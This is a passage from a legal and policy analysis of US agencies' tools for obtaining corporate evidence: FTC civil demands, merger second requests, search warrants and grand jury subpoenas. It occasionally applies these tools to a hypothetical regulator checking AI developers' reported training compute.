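Special report orders are the closest to self-enforcing. If a corporation misses the deadline, the FTC's general counsel can send it a notice of default, and a daily penalty starts to accumulate after a grace period. Inflation adjustments have raised the penalty from $100 a day in the salt case to several hundred dollars, but the government still has to sue to collect it. That amount is trivial for a company that spends billions of dollars a year on chips, so the real threat is a court order backed by contempt. The European Commission can impose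 a much larger penalty for resisting an inspection, up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day, or about $1.4 million a day for a company with $10 billion in yearly sales.

Agencies nearly always win enforcement cases. Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group that wants tighter limits on agency power, says courts rarely refuse to enforce an administrative subpoena, and that it is "almost unheard of" for one to block enforcement before the agency has asked for it. But winning can take years. In the salt case, almost two and a half years passed between the FTC's demand and the Supreme Court's decision in February 1950. Few contested demands go that far, but a developer might be willing to pay legal fees for two years of delay, particularly if the model would be obsolete by then.

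### Demands that ask for too much

An agency can write a broad demand with little effort, but a company may have to spend a great deal to answer it. Investigators also have a good-faith reason to ask for too much, because they don't know what records the company has or what it calls them. The relevance test does little to restrain them. A court judges relevance by the purpose of the investigation, which the agency defines in its own resolution, so a broader resolution makes more documents relevant.

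The FTC has acknowledged the problem. In a comment to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, staff of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection wrote that an agency should exercise restraint in deciding to issue a demand and in drafting it, and should weigh its need for the information against the burden on the recipient. The FTC bureau had set up a working group on this in April 2017 and announced changes that July, including demands that covered shorter periods and more time to respond where appropriate. The changes were useful, but they were the bureau's own policy, so later leaders could drop them without asking Congress or a court.

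A narrow demand for compute records would usually be more informative and take less work. A regulator that asks for every log from a large cluster may wait months for data it lacks the staff to read. It would do better to start with the summary table the developer used to calculate its declared figure, then ask for the underlying logs for a few days of the regulator's choosing.

The FTC's demand to Media Matters for America shows how broad a civil demand can be. Media Matters, a left-leaning nonprofit that monitors the media, had reported that advertisements on the social network X appeared beside extremist posts. According to the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, the FTC demanded all the group's analyses or studies relating to social media advertising or digital advertising platforms, along with all the data and code needed to replicate them. It also demanded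 communications with "any other person" about requests to label content as hate speech or misinformation, and all of the group's regular financial statements and budgets.

### Media Matters and the claim of retaliation

Media Matters argued that the FTC had issued the broad CID to punish it for its reporting, in violation of the First Amendment's protections for speech and the press.

| Date | What happened | Time since the demand |
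|---|---|---|
| May 20, 2025 | The FTC issued the CID | – |
| June 23, 2025 | Media Matters sued | 34 days |
| August 2025 | A district judge blocked the CID with a preliminary injunction | About 3 months |
| October 2025 | The D.C. Circuit refused, by two votes to one, to suspend the injunction | About 5 months |
| April 16, 2026 | The FTC withdrew the CID | 331 days |

The dates of the CID and the lawsuit come from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*. The FTC was investigating whether advertisers had organized boycotts of particular media outlets. This investigation had a basis in antitrust law, since competitors who agree not to deal with someone may be breaking the law. The FTC could always send a CID to a group that was not itself under suspicion but might know about such an agreement, and the Justice Department has been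 able to do so since 1976. The dispute was about the FTC's motive.

District Judge Sparkle Sooknanan concluded that Media Matters would probably be able to prove retaliation. Techdirt's *Federal Judge Delivers Judicial Smackdown To FTC's Politically Motivated Attack* (2025), an opinionated article, quotes her finding of "retaliatory animus". The ACLU of D.C. supports Media Matters, and its account, *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*, cites public statements in which FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson and others described the investigation's targets in political terms. Most recipients of a CID will not have statements like these to use, because agencies rarely leave evidence of their motives.

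The timing of the lawsuit was also unusual. As the Yale Journal on Regulation explains, a company that objects to an agency's demand must generally wait until the agency asks a court to enforce it. The rule makes sense for an ordinary demand, because the company faces no penalty for refusing in the meantime and can raise its objections when the agency sues, but it works badly when the demand itself causes harm. Media Matters said that the FTC's demands had disrupted its work and made outside partners wary of dealing with it, and this would continue whether or not the FTC went to court. For this reason, earlier D.C. Circuit decisions had allowed some First Amendment challenges to proceed before the agency sought enforcement. Media Matters had already won an injunction against a similar demand from the Texas attorney general.

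The FTC replied that the case had come to court too early and that the injunction endangered government investigations generally. Any target with a public profile could claim that an agency disliked its opinions, and a judge might then spend months examining the agency's motives before the agency received any documents. According to *Appeals Court Backs Media Matters in FTC Subpoena Fight*, published by Today's General Counsel, Judge Justin Walker, who dissented, called the evidence of retaliation "sparse".

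The majority's decision was narrower than the FTC suggested, though the agency's worry is reasonable. The two judges relied on the case's "unique and (thus far) undisputed facts", according to MediaPost's *Court Preserves Block On FTC Probe Of Media Matters*. An agency that produced evidence of an ordinary reason for its demand, such as a complaint or a document naming the recipient, might well get a different result. The judges were also deciding only whether to suspend the injunction during the appeal.

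The appeal may never produce a full decision on the merits. When the FTC withdrew the CID in April 2026, it asked the court to dismiss its own appeal because a settlement with three advertising agencies had "resolved the issues related to Media Matters", the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker reports. Media Matters at first said it would oppose the dismissal and accused the FTC of trying to avoid losing. The FTC's explanation may be true, since an agency that has stopped the conduct it was investigating has less need for a third party's records. Withdrawing the demand also avoided the risk of a precedent that other recipients could use.

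### NewsGuard and the 2026 rulings for nonprofit groups

At the end of April 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in favor of an anti-abortion pregnancy center that had gone to federal court over a New Jersey subpoena for information about its donors. Dreid (2026), in *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win*, reports that Media Matters immediately cited the decision to support its position that a court could block the FTC's demand before the agency tried to enforce it. The two organizations have very different politics, which is some reassurance that the principle does not depend on who is in office. But a demand for donors' names directly threatens freedom of association, so the decision does not necessarily help a company that only finds a demand expensive or embarrassing.

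In May 2026, a federal court ruled for an educational nonprofit concerned with transgender health and held that the FTC's investigation of it violated the First Amendment. The FTC sued the group the following month anyway. Techdirt's *FTC Sues Transgender Health Nonprofit* (2026) calls the lawsuit legally baseless and an attempt to punish the group for its speech. The FTC sees the subject as consumer protection. In July 2025 it asked the public for evidence that doctors or others were making false or unsupported claims about gender-related treatment for minors, or failing to disclose its risks, and it has long pursued other kinds of misleading health claims. Whatever the merits of the lawsuit, it shows that defeating an agency's demand for records does not stop the agency from suing with evidence it has obtained elsewhere.

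NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, made a related complaint when it sued the FTC in February 2026. According to Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn't Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026), the dispute began because the conservative broadcaster Newsmax was unhappy with its rating. NewsGuard objects to the FTC's investigation and to the terms of a merger settlement in the advertising industry, which it says discourage advertising agencies from using its ratings. The FTC justifies such terms on the same grounds as its boycott investigation, arguing that agencies controlling a large share of advertising should not coordinate to deny outlets revenue because of their politics.

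The D.C. Circuit heard NewsGuard's case in autumn 2026. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the judges pressed NewsGuard's lawyer on what harm the investigation and the settlement had caused. The court had apparently not ruled by early December. The question of harm matters to anyone hoping to repeat Media Matters' success, because a recipient who cannot show present harm may have to wait for the agency to bring an enforcement case.

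An AI developer that had publicly criticized the government could make a retaliation claim against a demand for its training logs. That claim would probably be harder to win than Media Matters' was, because logs of chip use reveal much less about anyone's opinions or sources than a newsroom's correspondence does. A regulator could also show that it had not singled anyone out if it sent the same questions to every developer above a published threshold, but if it picked its targets case by case, it would have to be ready to explain its choices.

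### Presidential control of the FTC

These disputes all concern an agency that Congress designed to be somewhat independent of the president. The FTC has five seats with staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three commissioners may belong to the same party. Under the 1914 act, the president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office. The Supreme Court upheld that protection in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), after President Franklin Roosevelt fired an FTC commissioner.

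In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He gave none of the reasons the statute required (Mayer Brown, 2026). Both sued. Bedoya later resigned, and a district judge ordered the FTC to let Slaughter return to work, but the Supreme Court suspended that order while it considered the case.

On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 for the president in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) quotes Chief Justice John Roberts as writing that the FTC "unquestionably exercises executive power". He reasoned that because the Constitution gives that power to the president, the president must be able to control the people who use it. Supporters of this view can add that voters cannot hold commissioners responsible if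 nobody they elected can remove them. When the Court suspended the order in 2025, Justice Elena Kagan warned that the president could now extinguish the agencies' "bipartisanship and independence", as the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC* reports.

The ruling does not change what the FTC can demand in a CID or how a court enforces it. But the commissioners who vote on the resolution, sign the demand and rule on the petition to quash now know that the president can dismiss them for any reason. A commissioner who thinks a demand is political can still refuse to sign it, but risks losing the job. There may be no commissioner from the other party to dissent, since the president can remove the minority members and leave their seats empty. The ruling also weakens the FTC's internal review of petitions, which was never very independent because the agency was judging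 its own demand.

In this respect the FTC has become more like the Justice Department, where the president has always been able to remove the officials who approve CIDs. But recipients of Justice Department CIDs can petition a court directly, while FTC recipients must go through the Commission first unless they can bring an early constitutional challenge, as Media Matters did. Congress could remove this difference by letting FTC recipients petition a court directly too, and the case for doing so is stronger after *Slaughter*.

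Some agencies may keep more protection. On the same day, the Court ruled separately that the administration had wrongly denied a Federal Reserve official the chance to argue her case before her dismissal, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. That ruling was narrow, and an agency with the power to investigate AI developers would be much more like the FTC than a central bank. If Congress created a compute regulator with a bipartisan board, it probably could not stop the president from firing its members. Congress would have to rely on rules about which developers the regulator selects, and on judges who can review its demands, to guard against politically motivated demands or leniency.

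## Using the merger waiting period to obtain evidence

A company that resists a CID can often gain by delaying, since only a court can enforce the demand. Delay usually hurts companies that want to merge, though, because they cannot complete a large deal until they have answered the government's questions.

Congress created this pressure in the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 (HSR Act). Before then, companies often completed mergers before either antitrust agency had time to examine them. According to the FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*, the agencies then faced long lawsuits, and established legal principles often prevented courts from undoing a merger even when the agencies could show it was illegal. The HSR Act gives the agencies advance notice of large deals and time to investigate them.

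### How the waiting period works

Whether companies must notify the agencies of a deal depends mainly on its value and sometimes also on the companies' size. The basic threshold, which the FTC adjusts every year, rose to $126.4 million in February 2025. Buyer and seller usually both send the two agencies a form with data about the deal, their businesses and their industry. They must then wait 30 days before closing, or 15 days for a bankruptcy sale or a cash tender offer, in which the buyer offers shareholders cash for their stock. If neither agency acts, they can close when the waiting period ends, or sooner if the agencies grant early termination.

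An agency that wants more information than the notification form provides can issue a second request before the first waiting period ends. The companies then cannot close the deal until 30 days after both have substantially complied with the request. The agency does not need a judge's approval or evidence that the deal is illegal. The material it requests only has to be relevant to the proposed acquisition.

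Suppose two companies receive second requests on June 1. If both comply by September 1, they can close on October 1. If one of them takes until December 1, they cannot close until December 31, and if one never complies, the waiting period never ends. The agency does not have to sue to get the documents, as it might with a CID.

Waiting harms merging companies. Employees may leave, customers may put off decisions, and lenders' offers eventually expire. Merger agreements also usually set a date after which either side can withdraw.

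This pressure lasts only as long as both companies want the deal and have not yet closed it. To have the same leverage, a compute regulator would need the power to stop a developer from doing something until it had answered. The pressure is also better at producing fast answers than honest ones. A company in a hurry has a reason to declare its answer complete too early, or to leave out the documents most likely to cause trouble. The Justice Department has recently brought cases over altered documents and a false certification.

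As of January 2025, companies that fail to file or don't wait face a civil penalty of up to $53,088 a day, far more than the daily penalty for ignoring a special report order. The penalty also applies to "gun jumping", or taking control of the other company before the waiting period ends. In one case, the oil producer EP Energy let its buyer and an affiliated company run important parts of its daily business before the deal closed. The three companies agreed to pay $5.6 million.

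The agencies also have to find deals that companies should have reported but did not. They read the news and trade publications, and they hear from competitors, customers and suppliers. In the fiscal year that ended on September 30, 2025, they received 31 late filings for deals that had already closed. The agencies generally do not seek penalties for an honest mistake if the company files promptly, explains the mistake and has not broken the rules before.

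### From notification to a decision

Both agencies read each notification, and if a deal needs a closer look, they use the clearance procedure to decide which of them will investigate, as they did for 189 deals in fiscal 2025. The investigating staff then have what remains of the 30 days to decide whether to issue a second request. In the meantime, they can ask for documents informally. *The DOJ/FTC Merger Review Process* (2022) includes the Justice Department's model letter for such requests. Companies do not have to answer these letters, but a convincing answer may spare them a second request.

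If 30 days are not enough, the buyer can withdraw its notification and file it again, which starts a new 30-day period. This "pull and refile" delays the deal by about a month, which the companies accept because a second request would probably delay it much longer.

A second request typically asks for business plans, analyses of competitors, data on prices and sales, and the emails of employees who work on these subjects. The companies and agency staff then negotiate over whose files the companies must search, how far back, and with what search terms. If 30 employees each handle 100 emails a working day, two years of their email comes to about 1.5 million messages. Cutting the list to 15 people halves that, but the agency will worry that someone dropped from the list had the most revealing emails. A company that cannot reach agreement with the staff can appeal to a senior official at the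 agency, but it has no quick way to bring the dispute before a judge.

The two sides usually also negotiate a timing agreement. Once both companies have complied, the law gives the agency only 30 days to finish its investigation, and the staff may have just received millions of pages. The companies therefore promise to wait longer than the law requires, in exchange for a more predictable schedule and perhaps a narrower request. They have good reason to agree, because an agency running out of time may sue simply to stop the deal from closing.

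When a company has finished its search, it certifies that it has substantially complied. The agency can dispute the certification if it thinks material is missing. Otherwise the final waiting period begins, and by its end the agency must let the deal close, settle or go to court. The FTC has also brought merger cases in its own administrative proceedings. But according to Law360's *FTC's Ferguson*, it now challenges mergers only in federal court, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned companies not to fight the change.

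### Cintas and UniFirst, March to December 2026

Cintas and UniFirst, the two largest US companies that rent out and launder work clothes, went through all of these steps in 2026 after Cintas agreed to buy UniFirst for about $5.5 billion.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since signing |
|---|---|---|
| March 10 | The companies signed the merger agreement | 0 |
| May 12 | Cintas was due to refile its notification after withdrawing it, starting a new 30-day period | 63 |
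| June 11 | The FTC issued second requests to both companies on the last day of that period | 93 |
| Early October | Both companies certified substantial compliance | About 205 |
| Early November | The 30 days that the law gives the FTC ran out | About 235 |
| December 2 | The FTC, seven states and the District of Columbia sued to block the deal | 267 |
| December 11 | The companies' promise not to close was due to expire | 276 |

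Cintas' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a notice to investors, gives the dates of the agreement and the second requests. *Cintas to refile UniFirst deal paperwork May 12* (Fortes, 2026) reports the withdrawal, and *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead* (Robinson, 2026) puts the certifications two months before the lawsuit.

The pull and refile gave the FTC another month but did not prevent a second request, which the companies took nearly four months to answer. They could have closed in early November, but they had promised not to close before December 11 unless the FTC ended its investigation sooner, as EconoTimes' *FTC, States Sue to Block Cintas’s Proposed $5.5 Billion UniFirst Acquisition* (2026) reports. This gave the FTC at least five extra weeks, and it sued nine days before that date. The companies have also agreed to a restraining order that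 would keep them from closing until the fifth business day after the judge rules on the request to block the deal.

Some of the evidence in the lawsuit probably did not require a second request. The complaint cites UniFirst's own analysis that the two companies together account for 51% of uniform rental spending in the US and Canada. A UniFirst presentation to investors had given shares that add up to the same figure. Other evidence would have been harder to get from public sources. According to *New York joins lawsuit to block Cintas' $5 billion purchase of UniFirst* (2026), the New York attorney general's office said that Cintas had offered deep discounts to keep national customers from switching to UniFirst. Facts like that usually come from internal sales records or customers. Cintas says the deal is lawful and that it will defend it in court.

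### How often the agencies use second requests

Few deals get a second request. In fiscal 2025, companies reported 2,006 deals and the agencies issued 41 second requests. The percentages in the table exclude deals for which the agencies had no power to issue a second request.

| Fiscal year | Deals reported | Second requests | By the FTC | By the Justice Department | Share of eligible deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
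| 2021 | 3,520 | 66 | 43 | 23 | 1.9% |
| 2022 | 3,152 | 47 | 25 | 22 | 1.6% |
| 2023 | 1,805 | 37 | 26 | 11 | 2.1% |
| 2024 | 2,031 | 59 | 30 | 29 | 3.0% |
| 2025 | 2,006 | 41 | 20 | 21 | 2.1% |

When companies report more deals, the number of second requests rises much less. Companies reported more than twice as many deals in 2021 as in 2020, but second requests rose only from 48 to 66. The extra deals may have been less worrying on average, but it seems at least as likely that the agencies had only enough staff for a few dozen long investigations a year. In that case, companies that merge during a boom face less scrutiny.

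Larger deals attract more attention. Ciani-Dausch, Belin and Hart report in *Latest Annual HSR Report Highlights Continuity and Divergence Under Second Trump Administration* that 32 of the 41 second requests in fiscal 2025 concerned deals worth at least $500 million. Four of the 19 deals worth more than $10 billion received one. But the agencies also issued four for deals worth between $150 million and $200 million and none for deals between $200 million and $300 million, so they look at more than price.

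The number of reported deals has risen since. Preliminary monthly figures for fiscal 2026 add up to 2,555, according to Robinson. The final count will probably be lower, because the preliminary total of 2,101 for fiscal 2025 was about 5% above the final one.

The agencies took action against 18 mergers in fiscal 2025, including two that were either not reportable or not reported under the HSR Act. In only five of the 18 did the agencies begin by suing without an agreed settlement. In the other 13, the companies settled, restructured the deal or abandoned it. Some no doubt expected to lose in court. Others may have had a defensible deal but been unwilling to spend another year defending it, so the waiting period gives the agencies bargaining power as well as documents.

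### How long an investigation takes and what it costs

The agencies' annual report gives the number of second requests but not the length of the investigations. Much of what outsiders know about their length comes from law firms that advise merging companies. Akin Gump's *Transparency In Merger Enforcement* (2026) draws on agency announcements, companies' securities filings, court papers and press releases. It finds that investigations that ended in the first half of 2026 had lasted 9.1 months on average, 8.0 at the Justice Department and 10.4 at the FTC. The average had peaked at 13.1 months in the third quarter of 2025. Before 2015 it was often below eight months.

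These are the best figures available, but they rest on few cases. The firm's breakdown of outcomes for the first half of 2026 covers only 16 investigations. The HSR Act requires the agencies to keep investigations confidential, so the firm misses any that neither the agency nor the companies disclosed, which probably ended quietly. The agencies have issued press releases about the outcome of only 14 of the 41 investigations in which they sent second requests in fiscal 2025.

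The averages also include time the agency does not control. Akin Gump appears to start counting when the companies sign or announce the deal. By that measure, the Cintas investigation took just under nine months, close to the average. Three of those months passed before the second request, and the companies took nearly four more to prepare their answers. The FTC had the complete answers for only two months before it sued. But the companies might have answered sooner if the FTC had asked for less.

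Figures for document volume and cost are much harder to find. The agencies' annual report does not include the number of documents companies hand over or the cost of complying, and Akin Gump measures only time. Companies know what they paid their lawyers and document reviewers but seldom have a reason to publish it. Claims that second requests are too expensive, or that a reform has made them cheaper, are therefore difficult to test.

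### The complaint that second requests ask for too much

Companies and their lawyers complain that a second request imposes a heavy burden before anyone has shown that the deal would do harm. The outcomes give them some support. In Akin Gump's data for the first half of 2026, the federal agencies allowed the deal to proceed in 14 of the 16 investigations. Seven of those deals required a settlement first. The other seven went through without a public settlement, after the companies had spent months collecting documents.

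The agencies can reply that about 98% of reported deals never receive a second request, and that they cannot tell which of the rest are harmless without investigating. A deal that goes through after an investigation does not show that the investigation was a mistake. The alternative is to investigate after the merger, which worked badly before 1976.

This is a good reason to keep second requests, but it does not justify their breadth. The company pays for the search and cannot close the merger until the search is finished, so agency staff have little reason to leave out a question that might matter. A judge would rarely get the chance to narrow the request.

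On July 23, 2026, the Justice Department announced a return to "targeted" second requests and published a model timing agreement for them. Companies can choose a fast track called Expedited Consideration. According to the law firm Goodwin, quoted in *DOJ Formalizes Targeted HSR Merger Review Process* (2026), they first hand over documents and data on the issues that the department thinks could decide the case, and the department's leadership must respond formally within a set time. The department can then close the investigation, change the second request or insist on a full answer.

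If the department is worried about one product that both companies sell, for example, it could start with the sales data and pricing emails for that product. It might learn within weeks that the companies rarely compete for the same customers. Under the usual procedure, the companies might also have to search the files of every other division before the final waiting period could begin.

The fast track may save companies less than the department promises. Baker McKenzie's *United States DOJ renews expedited merger review* (2026) warns that the department keeps complete discretion to demand full compliance. Akin Gump expects many companies to keep preparing a full answer anyway, because they would lose months if they started only after the fast track failed. The model agreement also commits companies to a longer wait before closing after substantial compliance, according to the law firm Morrison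 & Foerster, so a company that has to comply in full could wait longer than the law requires. The department also promised faster reviews in 2018, but average durations kept rising.

The new procedure does not apply to the FTC. Davis Polk's *DOJ Revives Expedited Merger Review Process* notes that the FTC has recently used similar "quick look" reviews in some cases but has not announced a formal fast track. Merging companies are therefore treated differently depending on which agency takes the case, which they do not choose.

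Akin Gump attributes the shorter investigations of early 2026 to the Trump administration's efforts to streamline reviews. The formal fast track came later, so it cannot explain them. The Justice Department had also been working through old cases from the previous administration, which had raised its average investigation length in 2025, and it has become more willing to settle. Judging the fast track will require figures for investigations that began after July 2026.

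### The court fight over the notification form

The agencies have also tried to get more information at the start. They have 30 days to decide whether a deal needs a second request. They consider the traditional notification form, which is nearly 50 years old, inadequate for modern mergers. In 2024 the FTC adopted a much longer form, which took effect on February 10, 2025, and required companies to say more about the deal, their corporate structure and the markets they compete in.

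Companies seem to have hurried to avoid the new form. They reported 213 deals in February 2025, up from 139 a year earlier, then only 75 in March, the fewest in any month since May 2020. The FTC estimated that the new form cost three times as much to complete as the old one, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Denying FTC Request, Fifth Circuit Ends Stay*. A second request takes far more work than either form, but it affects only a few dozen deals a year, while the form applied to about 2,000, most of which raised no concern.

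The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, had challenged the new form in a Texas federal court in January 2025, and Judge Jeremy Kernodle threw the form out on February 12, 2026. He held that the FTC had exceeded its authority, because the HSR Act lets it require only information that is "necessary and appropriate" for judging whether a deal might break antitrust law. He found that the FTC had not shown that the additions met this standard or that their benefits reasonably outweighed their costs. WilmerHale's *A Very Merry [Un]birthday to the New HSR Form* (2026) reports that he saw little or no evidence that the additions helped the agencies' reviews.

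The FTC replied that the judge had weighed the evidence wrongly and that the Chamber had no standing to sue. It is difficult to show what a form would reveal before anyone has used it, but by the time of the ruling companies had used the new form for a year. The share of deals that received a second request fell from 3.0% in fiscal 2024 to 2.1% in fiscal 2025. This is weak evidence that better information from the form helped staff rule out harmless deals earlier, because the form was in force for less than eight months of fiscal 2025 and a new administration took office during that year.

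On March 19, 2026, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, refused to keep the new form in force during the FTC's appeal (Katten's *FTC Reverts to Prior HSR Form After Fifth Circuit Denies Stay* gives the history). The agencies went back to the old form, though the FTC still accepted the new one from companies that preferred it. Later that month, the agencies asked the public how to improve the form.

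On May 26 the Fifth Circuit put the appeal on hold at the FTC's request, and the Chamber did not object. Squire Patton Boggs' *HSR Update* (2026) reports that the FTC was seriously considering revisions and aimed to publish any new proposal by the end of 2026. Judge Kernodle's ruling therefore stands for now, and no higher court has decided whether he was right. The agencies can still ask for much of the same information, as Cleary Gottlieb's *The Old HSR Form is Back (For Now)* points out, but only one deal at a time, through voluntary requests in the first 30 days or a second request.

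## Search warrants and grand jury subpoenas in cartel cases

CIDs and second requests both leave a company to search its own files. In a criminal investigation, a judge can authorize federal agents to search them without warning.

### Which cases become criminal

The Justice Department's general policy is to open a criminal investigation when it suspects a cartel. Judges treat cartel agreements as illegal in themselves, so prosecutors do not have to prove that they harmed competition. Under the Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division Manual*, criminal investigation may still be inappropriate if the law is unsettled, if the case raises truly novel questions, if past decisions by prosecutors may have caused confusion, or if the participants clearly did not grasp the consequences of what they were doing. (These details come from the fourth edition, which dates from the late 2000s. A notice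 of May 2025 on the Department of Justice's *Division Manual* page announced that a new edition was in preparation.)

The exceptions would matter in the early years of a compute reporting law. If developers and the regulator still disagreed about whether to count failed experiments, a prosecutor who followed the same policy would hesitate to charge a developer for leaving them out.

The FTC cannot bring criminal charges, so it must refer any evidence of a cartel to the Justice Department, which can threaten much harsher penalties. When the department announced charges against a supplier of erosion control products, it listed maximum penalties of 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine for an individual, and a $100 million fine for a company. A separate statute lets courts impose higher fines, up to twice what the conspirators gained or their victims lost.

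The Antitrust Division can begin with a preliminary inquiry, which takes a few weeks to a few months, or go directly to a grand jury if it already has a lot of evidence. According to *7-3.000*, a chapter of the Department of Justice's manual for federal prosecutors, before opening a preliminary inquiry the Division considers whether there is reason to believe that someone may have broken antitrust law, how much commerce is affected, whether another agency is already handling the matter, and whether the case is worth the staff time. Before opening a grand jury investigation, it also considers whether it would be likely to prosecute if the evidence confirmed the suspicion. The head of the Division has to approve each grand jury investigation.

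### Getting a warrant

Suppose an estimator at a paving company tells the FBI that her boss meets two rivals every month to decide who will win each road contract. She has seen a spreadsheet of future winners on his office computer. Agents compare what she remembers of it with the public bid results and find that she named the correct winner for eleven of twelve contracts.

If prosecutors sent the paving company a subpoena now, the boss might delete the spreadsheet. In its manual, the Department of Justice advises staff to consider a search warrant first. If they lack probable cause, they should consider building it before they interview anyone, send a demand or do anything else that would make the investigation public. They might, for example, ask the estimator to record a conversation with her boss.

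Once the evidence amounts to probable cause, an agent sets it out in a sworn affidavit covering both the crime and the place where the agents expect to find proof of it. The agent can rely entirely on what reliable sources have said, so the estimator does not have to appear before the judge. Her information must not be too old, but there is no fixed limit. The agent does not have to show that the company would destroy the spreadsheet if it received a subpoena instead.

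The warrant must describe with particularity the place to be searched and the items to be seized. A warrant for "all business records" could allow the general searches that the Fourth Amendment forbids, so it would be much safer to specify "bid files, calendars and messages exchanged with the two rivals since January 2024". Courts are fairly lenient about business records, though, and usually accept a description of the types of record that a business normally keeps at that location.

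A supervisor at the Antitrust Division must authorize a search warrant application before prosecutors submit it to a magistrate judge in the district where the property is. The judge hears only the government's side, and prosecutors file the affidavit under seal so that the company cannot read it. Under Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, agents have up to 14 days to carry out a signed warrant. They must search between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. unless the judge finds good cause for a night search, which the Division rarely requests.

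To get a warrant to search an AI developer, agents would need evidence of a crime, such as a knowingly false statement to a federal agency, rather than just an arithmetic mistake. They would also need reason to believe that the evidence was in a particular place. An engineer who had seen the job logs for an undeclared training run, and could say where the developer kept them, might provide enough information for the affidavit to meet both requirements.

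### The search and the fight over what agents took

FBI agents usually carry out the search. No Antitrust Division lawyer should be present at the search, though one stays available by telephone. Agents may try to interview employees during the search, and Division lawyers often question executives the same day, sometimes by going to their homes with agents. Employees can decline to answer, and a company's lawyer may tell them so, but *Responding to the Initiation of the Investigation*, a chapter in a handbook for defense lawyers, warns that discouraging them from cooperating could amount to obstruction of justice.

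Agents cannot read everything on a company's servers during a search, so Rule 41 lets them seize or copy whole storage devices and look for the relevant files later. The 14-day limit does not apply to this later review. Agents must leave a receipt for what they take. If an office holds two million files and the warrant covers three thousand of them, the government may leave with copies of all two million, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement of particularity. The alternative would be to keep agents in the building for weeks. In a data center, agents would have more reason to copy the job logs and billing records than to seize the chips, because the chips would reveal little about a run that had already ended.

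Some of the copied files will be confidential exchanges between the company and its lawyers, which the law generally protects. The prosecutors and the lead agent must not read these, so the department often has a separate "filter team" of its own staff remove them first. Companies dislike this because government employees decide what their colleagues may see, and some judges have insisted that a court or an outside lawyer sort the files instead.

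A company can contest a search only after it has happened. It can ask a judge to order the return of its property, and if the case goes to trial, a defendant can try to exclude the evidence by showing that the agent lied in the affidavit or that the warrant was too vague. These challenges are difficult to win. Even if a warrant is defective, courts usually admit the evidence if the agents reasonably relied on the judge's approval. The company's main protection is therefore the magistrate judge's decision whether to issue the warrant, which is made without the company's participation.

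Defense lawyers treat a search as a very bad sign. *Dealing with the Antitrust Authorities*, another practitioners' guide, advises them to assume that the government already strongly suspects a crime and probably has some evidence.

### Grand jury subpoenas

The Division serves grand jury subpoenas in virtually every criminal investigation, even when it also uses search warrants. The grand jury is formally independent, but prosecutors decide what to ask for and draft the subpoenas. A grand jury normally sits for up to 18 months, and a court can extend that by six months.

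| | Search warrant | Grand jury subpoena |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed | Probable cause | No probable cause |
| Speed | Agents leave with the evidence or copies of it | The company usually gets considerable time to search |
| Warning | None | The company knows as soon as it receives the subpoena |
| Scope | The place and items in the warrant | The company's relevant records wherever it keeps them, and testimony from witnesses |
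| Who picks out the documents | Agents | The company |
| Risk of destruction | Low once agents have arrived | Higher, because the company has the files until it hands them over |

Prosecutors can reduce the last risk with a "forthwith" subpoena, which usually requires an answer within a day. The department reserves these for exceptional cases, such as when someone may flee or destroy evidence, and expects judges to scrutinize them. The Division's standard subpoena also contains long instructions on preserving electronic data, which list the types of file and where on the company's systems they might be. The company must hand over this data in electronic form, since a million log entries would be nearly useless on paper.

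As with a CID, prosecutors write a subpoena without knowing what records exist, and most disputes over it end in negotiation. They may accept a representative sample or let the company postpone part of its answer. They should put every postponement in writing. Otherwise a company later found to have withheld or destroyed a file could argue that prosecutors had told it that it didn't have to produce that category, which would make an obstruction case much harder. Prosecutors can also make the employee who gathered the documents testify to the grand jury about how the company searched for them.

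If prosecutors learn that a company has deliberately withheld documents subpoenaed by a grand jury, the Department of Justice advises them to consider a search warrant instead of giving the company a second chance to produce them. The withholding may supply the probable cause, because obstructing a grand jury is a crime. A company that has received a subpoena could therefore still face a search.

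Prosecutors can also subpoena records from third parties, commonly telephone companies and banks, without alerting the suspect. A telephone company does not have to tell its customer, and prosecutors enclose a request that it keep the subpoena secret. Banks typically agree to keep it secret for a set period, and in some circumstances a court can order secrecy. Prosecutors who suspected an AI developer of lying about its compute could subpoena its cloud provider in the same way. They might obtain months of billing records before the developer knew about the investigation, without entering a building. This would not work if the developer owned its data centers.

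### Why a company cannot plead self-incrimination

The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to incriminate themselves, but it does not protect corporations or partnerships, so a company must hand over subpoenaed emails even if they prove its guilt.

The employee who keeps a company's records may be one of the conspirators. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that such an employee must still produce the records, even if doing so incriminates him personally. In return, the government may not tell the jury that he produced them. If a developer's head of infrastructure hands over a spreadsheet in which he halved the company's compute figure, prosecutors can use the spreadsheet against him, but they have to prove by other means that it was his.

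Individuals have more protection for their own papers. The Fifth Amendment does not cover the contents of a diary that someone wrote voluntarily, but it can cover the act of handing the diary over, because doing so can amount to admitting that it exists, that the person has it and that it is genuine. Prosecutors can still compel the person to hand it over by obtaining immunity that covers only that act. A sole proprietor counts as an individual here.

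As in an FTC investigation, a witness before the grand jury can refuse to give incriminating answers until an immunity order compels them. The government cannot then use the testimony against the witness, except in a prosecution for lying. Prosecutors have to decide which of the people involved they most want to convict, because they may have to give one of them immunity to get evidence against the others.

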